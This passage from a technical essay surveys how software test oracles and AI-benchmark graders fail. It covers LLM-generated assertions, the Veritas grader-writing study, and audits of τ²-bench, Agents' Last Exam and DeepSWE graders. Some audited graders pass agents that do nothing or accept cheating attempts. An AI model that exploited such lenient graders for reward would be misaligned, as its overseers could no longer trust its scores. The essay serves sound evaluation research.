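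One defect was in a multiplication instruction that programs used to locate items in an array. Suppose item $i$ should be at address $f(i)$, but the faulty instruction gives $g(i)$. A round-trip test, which stores a value and reads it back, uses $g(i)$ both times, so it gets the right value and passes as long as the wrong addresses don't overlap. SECTOR's holding-pattern test had a similar flaw.

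The defect became apparent when a program failed to open its input file. The Linux kernel had written the array of command-line arguments at the correct addresses, but the program read from the wrong ones. The agent fixed the instruction but never strengthened the test.

Other oracle defects had simpler causes. The test runner skipped one test because nobody had recorded its expected result. Some of the agent's improvised commands printed "IDENTICAL" even though an earlier step had failed. Another oracle could reject a healthy machine because it connected too late to receive the startup message it checked for.

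The agent also tested the compiler by having it compile itself. GCC first compiled the new compiler's source code, producing stage 1. Stage 1 compiled the same source to produce stage 2, and stage 2 compiled it again to produce stage 3. If the compiler works, stages 2 and 3 should be identical, byte for byte.

They were identical, but this relation also misses some errors, because a compiler can mistranslate a feature that its own source code never uses and still reproduce itself exactly. The agent therefore also started the whole operating system, typed commands and compared the responses with expected text. This revealed an error in how the assembler wrote 64-bit numbers, which the boot loader needed but none of the smaller tests had used.

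### Programs that agreed against the oracle

Agreement can also reveal a fault in the oracle. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to revive old scientific software and to build industrial programs from written specifications. Hidden graders compared the results with reference answers. While building and auditing the benchmark, the researchers found 28 defects in the graders, including 24 that made them reject correct work and two that made them accept incorrect work.

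In one task, three models' programs produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference, which used a scale factor that the specification never defined. In an industrial control task, where a program updates its outputs in repeated scans, three models' programs produced identical logs that ran one scan ahead of the reference. The reference had the timing wrong and contradicted an example in the specification.

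Running the reference program through the grader had not revealed the timing error, because the grader's expected answers came from that program. The three models' programs gave the researchers something outside the grader to compare it with. Three unrelated mistakes would be very unlikely to produce identical logs, so the matching logs suggested a common cause. That cause could have been a mistake the models shared, but the worked example showed that the reference was wrong.

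In another case, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The software that generated the task had repaired a self-intersecting polygon before measuring its area, but the grading code had not, so the two used different definitions of area. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the reference and the grading code measure the same quantity before deciding that the reference is wrong. They also recommend including a test with an expected answer worked out by hand from the specification.

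## Checks written by language models

Developers who have no known correct outputs and no second program to compare against can ask a language model to write the check, which may be one assertion in a unit test or a whole grader for an agent's task. Somebody still has to find out whether the check tests the intended property.

### Assertions that copy the code

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies of checks that models write or carry out. Its running example is a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, unless it is divisible by 100 and not by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year.

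Suppose a programmer forgets the exception, and the function returns true for 1900. A model that works from the documentation should assert that the result is false, and the test will expose the bug. A model that works from the code may assert that the result is true, because that is what the code returns, and its test will pass until someone fixes the bug. A golden test has the same weakness, but a reader can see that its expected value is a stored output, whereas the model's assertion looks just like one based on the documentation.

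Language models that write checks often get little besides the code. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), which covers 20 ways of generating assertions with language models, reports that 75% of them include the program in the prompt, 30% a specification and 20% documentation. Faults in the code then carry over to the tests. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which writing tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults the tests detected from 25% to about 14%.

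Copying can also make a test too strict. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (2026) describes building tests from a system's recorded responses. The responses contain timestamps and tracking numbers that change on every run, so a test that requires the whole response to match will soon fail on correct behaviour. The paper's tool has a model choose which fields to check, based on a written description of the test.

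Some generated tests check very little. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that coding agents' test files contain more statements that print a value than assertions. The agent can read a printed value, but printing it doesn't make the test fail when the value is wrong.

### How researchers evaluate generated assertions

Planting faults in a program shows whether a generated assertion can detect them. In Mughal and Bilal's review of 83 studies, only 13 checked their assertions or other oracles this way, while 52 compared the oracle with a known one, 19 inspected it by hand and three didn't assess it at all. Some studies used more than one method.

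Older studies planted faults more often. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (Fontes and Gay, 2021) reviewed 22 studies, most of which predate large language models, and 55% of them reported a mutation score. The closest figure in the newer review is 24%, which includes studies that used mutation testing for any purpose. The comparison is rough because the two reviews sorted studies differently.

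Comparing the text of two assertions can be misleading because a single word can determine whether an assertion is right, as with "expect true for 1900" and "expect false for 1900". *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025) cites a study that found no significant correlation between scores computed without running the tests and measures obtained by running them.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) counts a generated assertion as correct if it passes on the program under test. That works if the program is correct, but on a faulty program the same rule would also count an assertion as correct if it matches the faulty behavior.

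### Writing a grader before any attempt exists

A grader for an agent's task has to be ready before any agent attempts the task, so a coding agent that writes one sees the instructions and the starting environment but has no attempts to test the grader on. It may also rely on files that the grader won't receive later. And the instructions may leave out requirements, such as a company's rule that an agent must get confirmation before making a refund.

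Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, give the coding agent three aids, one for each difficulty.

The first is a list of the evidence that the grader will receive. For τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the list contains the conversation and the database's contents before and after it. If the database shows whether an agent met a requirement, the grader relies on it, regardless of what the agent wrote in the conversation. If none of the evidence shows whether the agent met a requirement, the grader leaves that requirement unchecked.

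In one τ²-bench task, an agent has to verify a bank customer's identity and record the verification. A grader written without the list accepted either the record or a conversation in which the customer gave a date of birth. When Zhang and colleagues removed the recording step from a correct run, this grader still passed the run. The Veritas grader required the record and failed the altered run.

The second aid is a searchable library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, banking and airlines. In an airline task, a customer with silver membership wants a cheap ticket with every free bag she is allowed. The agent writing the grader can't see the airline's policy. Without the library, the agent looked at existing bookings, found no bags on any ticket of that class and wrote a grader that required zero bags. But bookings only show how many bags travellers took, which can be fewer than the airline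 allows. With the library, the agent found that silver members get two free bags on a more expensive ticket, and inferred that they get one on the cheap ticket.

That was right, though partly a guess. The rule also came from another airline task in τ²-bench. Developers with a new kind of task would have to find or write a suitable library first.

The third aid is a set of nine authoring principles. The grader should judge results instead of details that the task leaves open, fail an attempt that does nothing, and use the loosest comparison that still separates correct results from incorrect ones. The agent must always deliver a grader that loads.

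A task about finding damage in a metal plate shows what the principles can add. The agent under test writes a program that locates the damage from ultrasonic signals. The environment starts with a placeholder program that always returns the centre of the plate. A grader written without Veritas required only a valid position on the plate, so it passed the placeholder. The Veritas grader made its own known-answer controls by simulating damage at three known points, and it required an answer within 3 cm of each. All three points were 5.7 cm from the centre, so the placeholder failed.

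### Five tests for an official grader

To measure how good the generated graders were, Zhang and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of each benchmark's official grader. Official graders can be wrong too, as the audits of SWE-bench found, so the researchers first put them through up to five tests:

1. The grader accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some attempts and rejects others.
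3. If someone deletes any one of its checks, the verdict on at least one attempt changes.
4. If a verdict contradicts an attempt's intended label, a person decides whether the grader or the attempt is at fault.
5. Three runs give the same verdicts.

The second test rules out a grader that passes or fails everything. The third is a form of mutation testing, and it tests the attempts as much as the grader. If nobody would notice that a check had been removed, the attempts don't test it. The fourth keeps researchers from quietly dropping cases the grader gets wrong, and the fifth measures only repeatability.

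On τ²-bench, the researchers made most of the attempts by editing reference solutions. They removed a step or changed a value to create near misses, which the grader should reject, and added harmless lookups to create correct alternatives, which it should accept. The official grader handled every attempt correctly on 89 of 146 tasks. On another 33, it accepted at least one near miss, and it caught an average of only 53% of the near misses on those tasks.

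On the other 24 tasks, the reference solution makes no change to the database, so an agent that does nothing also leaves it in the correct state. On 23 of these, the grader checks only the database and gives that agent full marks.

The researchers used all five tests on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, but only the first, second and fourth on two other benchmarks. Passing the tests shows that a grader can tell constructed attempts apart, which may be easier than judging what real agents do.

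### Defects in other official graders

Zhang and colleagues also audited Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks with a separate grading program for each. An AI agent read the programs for 82 tasks and reported 723 suspected defects. A second agent tried to refute each one and failed on 158. The researchers could test 70 of these by running a counterexample, which confirmed 36 and refuted two. One counterexample failed to run, and the other 31 tests were inconclusive because the reference solution itself didn't get full marks in the researchers' setup.

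The 36 confirmed defects affected 27 of the 82 tasks. Including the defects that survived refutation but lacked a successful counterexample would raise the number of affected tasks to 62. The reported defect was an overly lenient grader in 91 of the 158 surviving reports and an overly strict one in 29.

One grader for a data-processing task compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks even when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". Another was supposed to check a statistical analysis of survival times, but it only searched the script for five patterns of text. It passed a script that replaced the survival times with random numbers.

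DeepSWE, the coding benchmark that replaced SWE-Bench Pro in one company's index, also had weak tests. On 36 of 106 tasks, the reference patch still got full marks after one block of its changes was removed. Some of those blocks may not have mattered. When the researchers removed single lines instead, a patch still passed on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of them it had lost only a comment or documentation. Even so, the result is less favourable than the assessment in *SWEPatchTest*, in which nearly all of DeepSWE's tasks met the standard.

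### Agreement with the official graders

Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven other coding agents, all running the same model, GLM-5.2. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the generated and official verdicts, with missing verdicts counted as wrong. The last two benchmarks consist of command-line tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.787 | 0.726 |
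| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| Terminal-Bench | 33 | 0.465 | 0.387 |
| TB-Science | 39 | 0.548 | 0.474 |

Veritas's lead of 0.061 on τ²-bench is weak evidence by itself, because two runs of Claude Code, the best alternative there, differed by 0.083. The researchers had also used tasks from the first two benchmarks to design Veritas. They added the last two after fixing the design, so those give a fairer test, and Veritas led on both. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, however, OpenAI's own coding agent did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

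The authoring principles mattered most on τ²-bench. Removing them lowered kappa from 0.787 to 0.250, below the 0.563 that the same coding agent scored with none of the three aids. When the agent had the extra information but no advice on how to use it, it wrote more assertions and rejected more correct work.

### Why generated graders reject correct work

Even with the principles, the generated graders were too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas graders rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of damaged ones, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Only seven of the 189 attempts had no verdict, so missing verdicts explain little of the low acceptance rate.

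A check written by a language model can test the wrong property because it relies on a guessed answer. One Terminal-Bench task gives agents 11 protein sequences with certain positions marked and asks them to mark the matching positions in six more. Two graders written without Veritas derived their own answers, which were wrong, so they rejected the reference solution.

The Veritas graders checked the format and required every marked position to hold the right amino acid. They gave the correct verdict on all seven attempts, but each of the six wrong attempts had a missing or damaged answer file. A wrong answer in an intact, properly formatted file would probably have passed. One of the two mistaken guesses marked only positions with the right amino acid, so it seems to meet every condition the graders checked.

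Mughal and Bilal report the opposite tendency in generated assertions and other oracles. In their review, 38 studies mentioned weak or missing assertions and only 11 mentioned overly strict ones. A likely reason is that many researchers run each new assertion on a working program and discard it if it fails, which removes overly strict assertions but keeps weak ones. An agent writing a grader for a new task can't filter its checks this way because it has no correct attempt to run them on.

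When a grader supplies training rewards, false rejections may only slow learning, as they did in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, but an agent has nothing to learn from if the grader rejects every correct solution.

### Self-tests that share the grader's assumptions

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such graders are common. Three of the researchers also worked on Veritas. The team had 19 models write graders for 222 tasks and tested them on 4,993 hidden attempts, which included correct alternatives and deliberate attempts to cheat. Every model's graders were better at rejecting invalid work (79% to 96%) than at accepting valid work (21% to 70%). The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, rejected 94.6% of invalid work and accepted 67.4% of valid work.

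In the records of nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from graders that rejected every attempt at a task. These graders also improve a model's record on invalid work, since they reject all of that too. In a separate batch by GPT-6 Astra, 75 of the 222 graders rejected everything. Overall, the batch accepted 64.0% of valid work and rejected 95.0% of invalid work. For the other 147 graders, the figures are

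$$\text{accepted}=\frac{0.640\times222}{147}\approx97\%,\qquad \text{rejected}=\frac{0.950\times222-75}{147}\approx92\%.$$

Leaving out the worst graders is bound to improve the acceptance rate, but the size of the improvement suggests that most of the problem lies in graders that a single correct solution would expose. Many agents tried to write such a solution and run their grader on it. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty graders to see why this hadn't worked. For eight, the agent never got a correct solution to pass but delivered the grader anyway. The other eight passed the agent's tests because the agent had tried only solutions that the grader already allowed.

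One of these eight was for a Django task in which an agent has to fix a bug in certain database queries. GPT-6 Astra's grader rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`, apparently to stop agents from tampering with the tests. The task doesn't forbid editing such files, and one of them in Django contains ordinary code for database fields.

The agent tested its grader on a fix it wrote in `query.py`. The grader didn't run properly at first, so the agent repaired how the grader started other programs, read patches and reset the environment. The grader then accepted the fix and rejected an incorrect patch and an empty one. But the reference solution edits a different file, the `__init__.py` for database fields, and the grader rejected that solution and three superficial variations of it without running any of their code.

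Testing the grader on more fixes in `query.py` would not have revealed the mistake. Testing it on more incorrect patches wouldn't have helped either, because the grader would have rejected an incorrect patch to `__init__.py` for the wrong reason, and the test would have seemed to succeed.

The same model also wrote a grader for this task in different agent software. The only correct solutions it used to test this grader were again in `query.py`. The grader protected only the test files, and it correctly judged all four valid attempts and all ten invalid ones. Both graders passed similar self-tests, so those tests couldn't show which grader was sound.

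Yin and colleagues suggest tracing each of a grader's conditions to the task's requirements, then testing it with a solution that varies something the task permits. They haven't measured how well this works. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, does something similar for tasks with several valid solutions. Before the grader runs, people use the task's requirements to label alternative and defective solutions. The graders accepted all 85 alternatives, but the defective solutions they rejected, such as empty submissions, were easy to recognize.

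A grader's tolerances need a similar test, because they may be too tight for the specified method to meet. Liu and colleagues therefore solved each case in their benchmark with the method in its specification and recorded the remaining error.

### Tests written by a separate agent

An agent that starts without the earlier conversation may not overlook the same things as the agent that wrote the program. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small web services and tests for them from written specifications. The same model, without access to that conversation, then wrote its own tests, first from the specification alone and then from both the specification and the code. The researchers planted 46 faults to compare the two sets of tests.

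The original agent's tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average, and the separate agent's tests detected 95.4%. The separate agent did better on 11 faults and worse on one, and the two tied on the other 34. The original agent missed faults because it had left some behaviour untested. It hadn't misread the specification, since all the original programs were correct. For example, a retried payment should still count as the same payment if the user logs in again. The agent's code handled this correctly, but none of its tests covered it.

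When GPT-5.5, a model from another company, was the separate agent, the detection rate was 85.1%, no better than with the original agent's own tests. The study included only one such model, which is too few to tell whether using a different company's model generally helps.

One of the study's own checks was also faulty. Sion and April ran every test on a reference implementation and counted the test as invalid if it failed. They counted 323 of the separate agents' tests as invalid, but 282 of these failed because the researchers' program called them incorrectly. These were parametrized tests, which take their inputs as arguments, and the testing tool should call each one once for every set of inputs. The researchers' program called them with no arguments, so they crashed whether or not the code being tested was correct.

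The original agent exposed the mistake when, told that its code had failed, it replied that the errors came from how the tests had been called and left the code unchanged. When the researchers ran the tests properly, only 0.7% to 2.3% had wrong expectations, compared with the 7% to 11% they had first counted as invalid. In a simulated release gate, the separate agent's full set of tests had blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Running the tests properly reduced this to eight.

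The reference implementation served as a known-answer control, and the failure of hundreds of tests on this correct code was a warning sign. But the researchers' program recorded tests that crashed as failures, just like tests that ran and found a wrong result. Sion and April recommend that such programs reject tests they can't run instead of reporting them as failed.
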